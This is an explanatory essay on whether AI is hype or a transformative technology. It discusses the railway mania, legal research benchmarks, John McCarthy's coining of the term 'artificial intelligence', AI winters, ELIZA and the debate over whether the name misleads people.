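# Is AI hype or a transformative technology? Public perception and the effect of the name "artificial intelligence"

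## What are people disagreeing about when they call AI hype?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the common name for computer systems that do things people usually associate with thinking, such as answering questions, recognising faces or judging who should get a loan. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people have argued about whether AI is changing the world or whether its makers are overselling it. Large investments depend on the answer. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) reports that four of the biggest US technology companies told investors that they would spend roughly $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, mostly on data centers and the chips inside them.

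The two sides often talk past each other. "AI" refers to several different technologies, and "hype" to several different complaints.

### What the word covers

The oldest AI systems follow rules that people write by hand. For example, a programmer at a bank writes a rule to refuse any applicant who has missed two payments, and the program applies it to every applicant.

In machine learning, the programmer supplies records of thousands of past loans, including whether each borrower repaid, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions fit those records. It then scores new applicants with the resulting formula instead of a rule written by a person.

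A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, also learns from data, in this case an enormous quantity of text. It learns to predict how a passage continues, and further training teaches it to answer requests. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as web search. The model outputs a search request, and other software runs the search and returns the results. The model can then make further requests until it submits an answer.

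Two people who disagree about whether AI can do legal research may have tried the same model, one with tools and one without. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen language models on 413 research questions about US law, both as agents that could search the web and court opinions and without any tools. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9 percent of the questions fully right. The same model without tools got 8.7 percent.

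The gap between a chatbot and a bank's loan-scoring software is wider still. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *AI Snake Oil*, an extract from a book by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares the use of "AI" to a world where "vehicle" is the only word for any means of transport and fraudsters profit from the confusion. Kapoor told Princeton Engineering that the technologies people call AI often have nothing to do with each other underneath. Because they share a name, people can mistake a claim about one for a claim about another. An impressive result from a language model can make a company that sells software for scoring job applicants look more credible, and if the scoring software fails, readers may conclude that chatbots don't work either.

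### Hype, dismissal and some other terms

Researchers define hype in slightly different ways. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines it as any claim about an AI system's performance or abilities that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) emphasizes promises about the future and rising expectations, which are often followed by disappointment and occasionally by a breakthrough.

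Hype means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence for them. These claims can be frightening as well as hopeful, so a person who announces without grounds that AI will end all office work by next spring is hyping it. A claim can be hype when someone makes it and still come true later. Dismissal is the opposite mistake of claiming that a technology does or will do less than the evidence supports.

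A transformative technology changes the way much of the economy and daily life works, as electricity did. Someone can doubt the grander forecasts about AI and still think it is transformative. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), for example, rejects the view of AI as something like a separate species, but its examples of "normal" technologies are electricity and the internet.

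Three more terms come up throughout the debate. A label is the word people use for a system, and a company can change it without changing the system. Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability warrants. Someone who redoes a calculator's sums by hand trusts it too little, while a lawyer who pastes a chatbot's citations into a court filing without reading them trusts it too much. An AI winter is a period when funding and interest in AI fell after disappointed expectations, as happened in the mid-1970s and again around 1990. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) says earlier build-ups of hype helped cause those winters.

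### Five complaints under one name

A person who says "AI is hype" may mean any of these:

1. The systems cannot do what people say they can do.
2. The systems will not improve as fast as people say.
3. Companies will not earn back what they are investing.
4. Many products that companies sell as AI are not AI (a practice known as AI washing).
5. The technology is bad for people.

Any one of these five claims can be true while the other four are false. Suppose a company advertises a translation app as flawless, but it makes mistakes. The app may still be improving on schedule, making money, using real machine learning and harming nobody. Another company's chatbot may do everything the company says it does today, while the successor it promised for next year takes five years. Toothbrushes sold with "AI" on the box are a fair reason to distrust toothbrush companies, but they are not evidence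 about language models.

The complaint that AI is bad for people fits the word "hype" least well. MIT Sloan reported on a talk in which Narayanan argued that some AI tools in hiring, lending and criminal justice don't work, while others work exactly as claimed but people misuse them or use them to cause harm. If a tool works as claimed, nobody has exaggerated what it can do. Critics object to what it does, and better evidence that it works strengthens their objection.

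That leaves the complaint about money, which is probably the one people most often mistake for a judgment about the technology. In one well-documented case, the two judgments differed.

### The railways

In the 1840s British investors poured money into railway companies. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, puts the spending in 1847, the peak year, at about £44 million, or 7.3 percent of the country's economic output. Investors hoped for profits of 10 percent a year, which a few early lines had earned. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares, originally priced at £50, that rose to £120 and then fell to £20 by the end of 1849.

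The trains worked and people rode them, but the companies built track faster than traffic grew. In Odlyzko's figures, the length of line in service more than tripled, from 2,044 miles in 1843 to 6,621 in 1850, while revenue per mile fell from £2,202 to £1,918. By 1850 investors had put £246 million into the industry, and its annual revenue was £12.7 million, about 5 percent of that capital, before expenses such as coal and wages. In 1855 the *Economist* judged the railways an honour to the country as engineering, but "commercially, they are great failures".

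The railways changed the country anyway. Bogart, You and colleagues (2022), in *Railways, divergence, and structural change in 19th century England and Wales*, tracked population in 9,489 small localities. Because companies liked to build where they expected growth, the researchers isolated the effect of getting a station by using whether a locality happened to lie on one of the cheapest routes between the large towns. A station by 1851 added 0.87 percent a year to a locality's population growth over the next forty years, leaving it roughly 40 percent bigger than it would otherwise have been. It also cut the share of men working in agriculture by about 12 percentage points by 1881. Some of the population growth came from people moving around, as places 3 to 15 kilometres from a station grew more slowly than places further out. People have argued since the 1850s about the separate question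 of how much the railways added to the country's total wealth.

A transformative technology can still disappoint the people who funded it, mostly because competitors copy whatever works and prices fall. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating companies in the US kept 3.7 percent of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001, while the rest went to others, mainly customers.

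Critics of the comparison with AI include some of the people who know the railways best. William Quinn, a historian of bubbles, told Harford that the frenzy left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems. Odlyzko told him that Victorians at least understood what a railway was for, but he doubts that today's investors understand what generative AI is for. An earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, did eventually reward the investors who held on. The railways are evidence that a financial crash and a transformed economy can go together, but not that AI will bring either one.

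Plenty of people in finance now hold both views. The investor Ruchir Sharma, whose October 2026 essay appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), thinks AI has real value but the boom is fragile. He points partly to circular financing, in which large technology companies invest in AI firms, the AI firms spend the money on the large companies' services, and the large companies record that spending as revenue. *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) reports that in Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, the share who said companies were overinvesting exceeded the share who said they were underinvesting by a record 38 percentage points. Stringham, who helps companies adopt AI for a living, compares asking whether AI is overvalued to asking the same about the internet in 1996, when parts of it were wildly overvalued and other parts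 undervalued.

### One sentence, five questions: "AI will replace lawyers"

Suppose someone says that AI will replace lawyers, and someone else calls that hype. The evidence that would settle their disagreement depends on which of the five complaints the second person is making.

**Can the systems do the work?** Legal research is only part of a lawyer's job. *Lawyers*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to the occupation, also lists advising clients, representing them in court, negotiating settlements and drafting documents. The research test by Drozdov and colleagues is about as demanding as such tests get. Practising attorneys wrote the questions, and an answer counted as correct only if it met every requirement and every source it cited checked out. The best agent scored 42.9 percent by that standard and 85.4 percent with partial credit. Vendors will probably advertise the higher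 score, but the lower one is a better guide for lawyers, because an answer that misses the controlling statute can be worse than no answer. The test leaves out strategy, counselling and negotiation, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent could replace a lawyer.

A score like this also needs a human score for comparison. In an October 2025 study by the testing company Vals AI, the AI products beat the lawyers at research, though Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published* notes that key vendors did not take part.

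**Are they improving as fast as people say?** The claim that "AI will replace lawyers" can never turn out wrong, because it has no date. The models in the 2026 test came out between February and June of that year. By November 5, a model called Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.77 percent. That looks like fast progress, although the two figures are not strictly comparable. The earlier one covers all 413 questions, while 55.77 percent works out to 116 of the 208 questions in the benchmark's test set.

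AI can improve on tests without changing law offices, though. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, separate the invention of a method from the products built on it and from their adoption, and warn that testing a model doesn't reveal whether a product is useful. Employment figures are a better guide to whether AI is replacing workers, and so far they show no replacement overall. US legal services had 21,700 more jobs in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to Mehta's *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that legal occupations will grow about as fast as the average occupation through 2035, though this forecast, like any other, could be wrong.

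**Will the companies earn their money back?** The relevant evidence is prices, costs and whether customers renew. On the Vals AI leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon cost $8.74 per question, while Muse Spark 1.3 Max, ranked one place lower, cost 59 cents and got only one fewer question right. If that holds up outside the test, law firms will get cheap research and some AI investors will be disappointed, much as railway investors were.

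**Is the product AI at all?** A buyer has to find out what is inside the particular product, which might be an agent, hand-written rules for filling in forms, or paralegals doing the work. Benchmarks of language models can't answer this. A milder doubt is whether a specialised "legal AI" adds anything to a general chatbot. The coverage that Practice Source passes on suggests that ChatGPT, used properly, does about as well as the legal publishers' own products.

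**Is it bad for people?** That depends on which people. A client who could never afford a lawyer may be better off with an answer that is mostly right, or may lose a case because of the part that is wrong. Finding out requires evidence of what happens to clients, and test scores are a poor substitute. For young lawyers, the early signs are worse than the total job figures suggest. LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) describes this shift at large firms. Glinton (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI on the Legal Profession*, thinks the useful question is how AI is reshaping the structure of legal work, whether or not it replaces anyone. Job cuts alone don't show that the software works. A firm may let its juniors go because software now does their research, or because the partners have read that it soon will, and the juniors lose their jobs either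 way.

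## Where did the name "artificial intelligence" come from, and why did it last?

The name "artificial intelligence", now applied to loan-scoring formulas, chatbots and toothbrushes, first appeared in a grant application dated August 31, 1955. In it, four researchers proposed to spend two months of the following summer working on the subject at Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire. John McCarthy, who drafted the proposal, was an assistant professor of mathematics there. Marvin Minsky, at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning in networks of nerve cells. Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories.

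McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They didn't define intelligence or say whether any existing computer had it. They listed seven topics, including language, abstraction, self-improvement and "neuron nets", the ancestors of today's language models. They suspected that creative thinking might be orderly thinking with some guided randomness.

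They also thought that ten well-chosen people could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a summer. This was the field's first bad forecast, and it appeared in the same document that gave the field its name. McCarthy later called his hopes for the workshop "very much over optimistic".

### Why McCarthy chose it

McCarthy explained the name at least twice, decades later, and his explanations differ. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he said he was planning a workshop and "had to call it something". He had a vague feeling that he had heard the phrase before, but he never found where.

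McCarthy had given a more pointed reason in *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield* (McCarthy, 1989), where he wrote that he invented the term partly to escape association with cybernetics, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's name for the study of how animals and machines steer themselves towards goals. A thermostat does this by comparing a room's temperature with its setting and switching the heating on or off. McCarthy thought the cyberneticists concentrated too much on this kind of feedback, and he didn't want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

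McCarthy had already had some trouble with another name. In the early 1950s he and Shannon began collecting papers for a volume called *Automata Studies*. He told the museum's interviewer that he had hoped people would write about artificial intelligence. One or two did, but several others wrote about automata, the abstract machines that mathematicians define by a set of states and rules for moving between them. One of those papers was a famous early one by the logician Stephen Kleene, so McCarthy admitted he had no right to complain. The experience may have made him want a blunter title for his next project, though he didn't make that connection in the interview.

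The break with the older fields was less clean than McCarthy's review suggests. *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Kline, 2011) uses unpublished archives to trace what Kline calls complex relationships among the three fields in the 1950s. The fields had people in common. The 1955 proposal lists the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, whose work on neurons had helped to inspire cybernetics, among the researchers on neuron nets. Hertog, writing in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, reports that McCulloch also dropped in on the workshop for a few hours to argue that the human brain is a Turing machine.

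### Did he choose it to win funding?

In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh calls AI an "intellectual brand invented to win funding for a summer research workshop". His lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, also apply the word "brand" to many other academic fields, including his own, so he doesn't mean it as an insult.

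The surviving records support part of this. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the first known use of the term is in the proposal the four men sent to the Rockefeller Foundation. McCarthy requested $13,500 for two months. Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks and told McCarthy he hoped this wouldn't seem overcautious. Wikipedia's *Dartmouth workshop* adds that McCarthy and Shannon had met Morison in June 1955, before submitting the proposal, and that Morison was already unsure about paying for anything so visionary.

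McCarthy put the name at the top of a funding request. The idea that he chose it to appeal to a funder is an inference, and neither of his own explanations mentions money. The archive center suggests instead that the field was so new that he needed a term to explain it. If the name was a sales pitch, it didn't work very well, since Morison had doubts before he read the proposal and granted little more than half of what McCarthy asked for. Haigh's argument is better supported for the following decades, when researchers did use the name to tie modest projects to a grand aim and win support for them.

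### The names that lost

Not everyone at McCarthy's workshop liked the name he chose. A history quoted in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* describes considerable disagreement there about what to call the field, with cybernetics and automata studies among the candidates. Each alternative would have led outsiders to expect something different from the field.

"Cybernetics" suggests self-steering devices, and perhaps a general theory of animals and machines. "Automata studies" suggests theorems, and few newspaper readers would have expected a field with that name to threaten their jobs.

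Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who came to Dartmouth with a program for proving theorems in logic, used "complex information processing", which sounds like office data processing. They also liked "simulation of cognitive processes", which makes the work a branch of psychology. A simulation should solve problems the way people do, mistakes included, so a machine that played perfect chess by inhuman methods would count as a failure.

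In Britain, Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh preferred "machine intelligence", a name about as ambitious as McCarthy's but without the hint of fakery in "artificial". The different name did not protect Michie when funding ran short. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes how the Science Research Council, which had helped to fund his department, came to doubt the results and commissioned the mathematician James Lighthill's critical report on the whole field.

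"Artificial intelligence" was a more modest term than "mechanical brain," though people now tend to think of it as immodest. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, published *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. According to Haigh's *Conjoined Twins* in Communications of the ACM, Berkeley counted any machine as a mechanical brain if it handled information, moved it between its parts and flexibly controlled the order of its own operations. His readers could build one at home from two light bulbs, some switching relays and a pair of paper-tape readers. By that standard, every payroll computer was already thinking. AI researchers retreated from Berkeley's position by reserving the word "intelligence" for things computers could not yet do, such as learning or using language.

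### Simon's footnote

Simon never much liked the name because of the word "artificial", whereas most of today's critics object to "intelligence". In a footnote to *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969, he lists his dictionary's synonyms for "artificial", including "sham", "spurious" and "trumped up" (Simon, 1996, a later edition with few changes to this chapter). He wanted the word to mean only "man-made". His own group's alternative, which used the word "simulation", had the same problem, because the same dictionary defined "simulate" as having the appearance of a thing without the reality.

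He concluded that the phrase was probably here to stay and that "it may prove easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it". He expected that people would eventually be so used to the name that it would stop attracting empty rhetoric. The name did stay, but people were still arguing about it more than fifty years later.

Data from Google's Ngram tool, which counts how often phrases appear in a large collection of books, support the first half of his prediction. In Haigh's plot of the data from 1955 to 1980, mentions of "artificial intelligence" stall for a few years in the mid-1960s, recover by 1970 and then climb steadily, while "cybernetics" and "automata" drop sharply.

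The name probably lasted more because of the positions of the people who used it than because of its merits. McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon founded the three leading American AI laboratories, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and all four won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in its first decade. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh counts seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, whose eight authors all had degrees from MIT or Stanford.

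Whether work counted as AI could depend on whether the people who did it belonged to this community. In 1968 a team at the Stanford Research Institute published A*, a method for finding the shortest route, which they had developed for a robot called Shakey. A* became a standard piece of AI. Edsger Dijkstra had earlier published a closely related method for the same job, but his counted only as an algorithm because he had no connection with AI.

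### Working under other names

Histories usually date the first AI winter to the mid-1970s, after Lighthill's report, but Haigh found that researchers weren't dropping the name then, even though money was tight. The AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978. The cuts may well have hurt a few famous laboratories, but people elsewhere were still joining the group.

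People abandoned the name mainly after the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules gathered by interviewing specialists. The best-known one, XCON, started with 480 rules for turning customers' computer orders into plans for building the machines. Its owner, the Digital Equipment Corporation, said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. During the boom, promoters were already offering "expert systems" as a less controversial name than AI, and by the late 1980s the two phrases were equally common in books.

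At the American AI conference in 1984, the computer scientist Drew McDermott described a possible collapse of the AI boom in which funding dries up and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". Much of this had happened within about five years. Companies found that programs meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain them. Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems in 1989, and few other firms could afford that.

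Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how the idea behind expert systems came back in the 1990s as "business logic". This is a very clear case of a new label for much the same rule-based software.

Researchers who worked on neural networks had two reasons to call their work "machine learning" rather than "AI". The name "AI" was tainted, and it also didn't describe what they did, because by the 1980s it meant programs that manipulate symbols according to hand-written rules. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed attempts to learn from random networks in two sentences. Many specialists in pattern recognition had trained in engineering schools and had never thought of themselves as AI researchers. The US defence research agency ARPA classed its speech recognition projects of the 1970s as AI, while IBM's group, which used statistics to work on the same problem, did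 not consider its work AI.

Universities were slower to change. AI courses continued, and the standard textbook from 1995 onwards was Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Edinburgh's AI department became part of a new School of Informatics in 1998, but the school also included computer science and cognitive science, so it would have needed a broader name anyway. At Manchester, where Haigh was a student, one member of the AI group insisted in 1994 that "AI" should stand for "automated inference".

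Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its low around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. In Google's book counts, "artificial intelligence" was less than a third as common in 2010 as at its peak, and still falling. These counts can't distinguish people who stopped working on AI from people who continued under another name. They also reflect the English-speaking world, whereas in South Korea, AI publications and funding rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

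### Why some people added "general"

Meanwhile a few researchers had the opposite complaint, that "AI" had come to mean something too modest. Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, observed that nobody talked about reproducing the full range of human intelligence any more and that the field had retreated into "specialized subproblems". A program that could only play chess or read checks counted as AI. McCarthy, who had introduced the name, had started saying "human-level artificial intelligence" for what he had originally meant.

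The adjective "general" caught on. In the early 2000s Ben Goertzel was editing a book about machines that could handle many kinds of problems and learn new ones, and he needed a title that would distinguish them from single-purpose programs. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested *Artificial General Intelligence*, and the book came out under that title in 2007. It turned out that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the same phrase in a 1997 paper on military technology. The term "AGI" restored roughly the ambition of the 1955 proposal and left "AI" available for more ordinary products.

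### How it came back

In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two human champions on the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM called it artificial intelligence. Neural-network researchers were slower to adopt the name. That same year, the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists to help choose its papers, but few accepted. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, easily won a leading image-recognition competition. Investors rushed to fund the technology, which they at first mostly called machine learning or deep learning. In 2013 Facebook named its new laboratory Facebook AI Research and put Yann LeCun, a neural-network pioneer, in charge. OpenAI, founded in 2015, also used the term. By the early 2020s "AI" mainly meant neural networks, which AI textbooks had dropped in the 1980s.

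Few computing terms have come back into fashion as "artificial intelligence" has. In his slides, Haigh compares it with "electronic data processing" and "management information systems", two terms from the 1950s that once sounded futuristic. The closest parallel he finds is "cashless society", which was fashionable in the 1970s, the 1990s and again in the 2010s, possibly because it is so vague about what will replace cash. "Artificial intelligence" is vague in the same useful way. McCarthy's term named a goal that nobody had reached, so anyone with a new method could claim to be working towards it, whereas "expert systems" named a method and had nothing else to refer to when that method disappointed people.

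Haigh also wonders whether science fiction helped the name last, since "artificial intelligence" evokes stories of self-aware machines and "knowledge-based system" does not. That may be why the public remembered the phrase, but it can't explain the timing of the name's decline and return. Films often featured thinking machines in the 1990s too, while authors were using the name less every year. Companies went back to it once they had systems that worked well enough to sell.

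## Is the name misleading?

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2023), thinks a different phrase in the 1950s might have prevented a lot of today's confusion. He agrees with a Twitter user who answered the question "What is artificial intelligence?" with "A poor choice of words in 1954", though the date is off by a year.

Critics of the name have several complaints. The most common one is an argument with four steps:

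1. "Intelligence" implies understanding, purpose or general ability.
2. The systems don't have these.
3. People who hear the name assume that the systems do have them.
4. So the name gives people false beliefs about the systems.

Whether listeners jump to conclusions when they hear the name "artificial intelligence" is a factual question about listeners. Philosophers and computer scientists can argue about what "intelligence" implies and whether a machine has it, but even a perfect definition wouldn't show how listeners interpret the name.

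### "Artificial" or "intelligence"?

"Artificial" can describe something real that people make, as in "artificial light", or an imitation, as in "artificial flowers". People will expect real intelligence if they hear "artificial intelligence" in the first sense, but if they hear it in the second, they will expect an imitation and the argument fails at its third step.

People who object to the word "artificial" think it makes the technology sound worse than it is. Herbert Simon worried that the word suggested something fake, as in artificial flowers, since his dictionary gave "sham" as a synonym. Donald Trump apparently shares this concern. The New World's *Trump officially renames AI 'super intelligence'... because it 'sounds much better'* (2026) quotes his complaint that "the other word is a fake word".

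People who object to "intelligence" think the name makes the technology sound better than it is, but some of them like the word "artificial". Litt (2026), in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, argues that the way people talk about AI already puts far too much emphasis on intelligence and far too little on artifice. Krycho, in his blog post *Naming Policy*, agrees that language models are artificial but won't call them intelligent, because the word carries several centuries of claims about what it is to be human.

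### What does "intelligence" promise?

AI researcher Drew McDermott warned sharply about words like this eight years before he described, in 1984, how the AI boom might collapse. *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) attacked his colleagues' habits and placed AI on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of "crackpottery".

One of McDermott's targets was the "wishful mnemonic". A mnemonic here is the name a programmer gives to part of a program as a reminder of what it is for. The name doesn't affect how the program runs. *wishful mnemonics* (levon003, 2023) includes a passage, taken from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in which McDermott imagines a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND. The researcher has assumed what he ought to demonstrate, and he may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott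 suggests calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believes that it carries out some part of understanding.

The essay *Truly Part of You* gives another of McDermott's examples. A program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking the label HAPPINESS to the label STATE-OF-MIND. Neither label is linked to anything else. If the programmer renames the second one G1073, the program contains only the statement that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious".

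McDermott was writing about names inside programs and wasn't asking anyone to rename the field. He added that most AI workers are responsible people who produce good work despite the pitfalls. But his test is also useful outside programming. If a bank's loan-scoring software were called G0034, its seller would have to promote it by how often it predicts correctly. Giving that name to a language model that has proved an open theorem would not change what it had achieved.

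Test names can be wishful too. The "LU" in SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks for computers, stands for "language understanding". The linguist Emily Bender's encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists SuperGLUE among the tests that people have promoted and accepted as measures of general ability. In 2021, Microsoft researchers announced that the model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE. That result is about the model's score on particular questions, and someone still has to show that those questions measure understanding.

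Defenders of the name reply that "intelligence" need not imply understanding, because one can define it by what a system does. They usually cite Alan Turing, although he avoided defining it. In 1950 he called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He replaced it with a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Tucker (2022) argues in *Artifice and Intelligence* that Turing wasn't offering the game as a version of the old question. She may go slightly too far, since Bender points out that he described the old question and its replacement as "closely related".

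Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did offer a definition, in their 2007 paper *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be any world that a computer could simulate and that gives the agent observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so the simplest environments count most. The agent's intelligence is the sum of the weighted rewards over all environments. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

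The formula includes two of the three things that critics take "intelligence" to imply, a goal and breadth, but leaves out understanding. The agent's goal is only to collect reward, but it has to do well in many different environments. A program that plays superb chess and does nothing else would get a very low score. So even this definition, which suits the defenders better than most, requires a breadth that many products sold as AI lack.

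### Do names have to be accurate?

A bolder defence is that an established name doesn't have to describe anything. "Atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", but physicists kept the word after they learned to split atoms in the twentieth century, and schoolchildren learn it without much trouble.

In *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*, Willison (2024) made a similar case for the term AI. He agreed with critics that language models aren't intelligent in the sense they mean, but noted that people have used the term for this kind of research since 1955. His claim that the critics' point wasn't helpful annoyed readers who had spent years making it. Two days later, in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he apologised for having been "rude and unfair".

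The comparison with atoms is weaker than it looks, because few English speakers think of the Greek meaning of "atom" when they hear the word, whereas everybody knows what it means to call a person intelligent. "Koala bear" is a closer comparison, and some people do think koalas are bears.

Willison also argued that McCarthy and his colleagues had a reasonable definition and that science fiction "redefined it from under them". A reader replied that stories had featured machines with human-like intelligence since the nineteenth century, and that McCarthy probably knew it. The chronology supports the reader. Bender lists Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", and Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s. Whether or not they intended it, the researchers chose a name that the public would connect with fictional thinking machines.

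### Do the systems lack understanding?

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published *ELIZA*, which explains how a program of the same name held typed conversations in English. The program clearly had no understanding, but people credited it with understanding anyway.

ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords from a ranked list. The keyword led to a template that split the sentence into pieces, and another rule put some of the pieces into a stock reply. For example, if the user typed "It seems that you hate me", a template that matched "you" followed later by "me" split the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The program dropped the opening, kept the words between "you" and "me", and printed "What makes you think I hate you". It would have done the same with "admire" or a nonsense word in place of "hate". If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on" or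 returned to an earlier remark by the user.

Weizenbaum's best-known script made ELIZA respond roughly like a psychotherapist, because a therapist can get away with seeming to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is some reason for it. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, so they supplied the understanding themselves. Weizenbaum reported that some were very hard to convince that they weren't talking to a person. In Bender's retelling, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that he wouldn't see her conversation with the program.

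People now call this the ELIZA effect. It is a form of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits such as understanding to nonhuman things. It shows that fluent conversation is poor evidence of understanding. Weizenbaum wrote that a better test is whether someone can "draw valid conclusions" from what he is being told. ELIZA couldn't do this because it discarded nearly everything users typed.

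Weizenbaum (1967) argued in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that the purpose of a conversation determines how much understanding is enough, and that absolute understanding is impossible for both people and machines. A travel agent who books the right flight has understood the customer well enough, even if he doesn't know why she dreads the wedding she is flying to. If Weizenbaum was right, critics who say that AI systems don't understand also need to say what the understanding is for.

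### The AI effect

When a computer masters a task that seemed to require intelligence, people tend to decide that the task never required it. This is called the AI effect, and defenders of the name "artificial intelligence" suspect that it explains much of the criticism. Weizenbaum described the effect in the opening paragraph of his ELIZA paper. He wrote that once someone explains how a program works, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks he could have written the program himself, and moves it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum hoped his readers would reassess ELIZA in the same way.

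Ada Lovelace gave a still older description when writing about the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century. In a passage that Halpern quotes in *No Ghost in the Machine*, she warned that people first overrate a remarkable new subject and then, "by a sort of natural reaction", undervalue it once they find they had expected too much.

The AI effect sometimes comes from prejudice and sometimes from people learning something. Many people once assumed that a machine would need something like a human mind to play chess well. When programs won by searching huge numbers of moves, it was reasonable to conclude that chess had been a bad test. Bender makes the same point about conversation, which would have seemed like good evidence of thought in 1950 but no longer did after ELIZA.

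Changing the test every time a machine passes it is less reasonable. One way to tell the difference is to look for a critic who set out a test before any machine could pass it, as Weizenbaum did.

### What do the theorems change?

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians could not settle for decades. A system that takes a problem stated in ordinary mathematical prose and proves something new about it has drawn valid conclusions from what it was told, so by Weizenbaum's test it understands at least some mathematics. Newell and Simon's 1956 program also proved theorems, but its input was logical formulas, not English.

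The proofs also show that a computer can come up with something new. Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate any thing" and couldn't anticipate any mathematical truths. That may have been true of Babbage's design, but it is no longer true of computers in general.

Bender's subtler objection is that people infer abilities such as reasoning from a model's scores on a limited set of test questions, when the model may only be tracking which words tend to follow which. A model's proof of a previously unproved theorem is much harder to explain this way than a test score, because the proof couldn't have been in the training text and a proof-checking program can confirm every step.

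Her related claim that language models only manipulate the form of language is harder to refute with a theorem, because a formal proof is a manipulation of form. The program that checks a proof follows rules about symbols, and nobody thinks it understands them. In mathematics, handling the symbols correctly is enough to be right, so a machine without understanding might do better there than anywhere else. But finding a proof is far harder than checking one. If a machine can find proofs without understanding, then understanding contributes less than most people supposed, and the critic should explain what else a system with understanding could do.

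Some critics would deny that a machine is intelligent however well it performs. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing a word of the language. Searle granted that the man's answers could be perfect, but denied that correct output is ever enough for understanding, so no proof, however impressive, could count against his view. The same is true of the view that intelligence requires consciousness.

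The theorems are also weak evidence that AI systems have purposes of their own or general ability. A system can prove a theorem because somebody asked it to, without caring whether the theorem is true. And success in mathematics doesn't carry over to everything else. The best models still get many of the questions in Vals AI's legal research test wrong. A human mathematician would probably do worse, but AI models, unlike mathematicians, are marketed for legal research.

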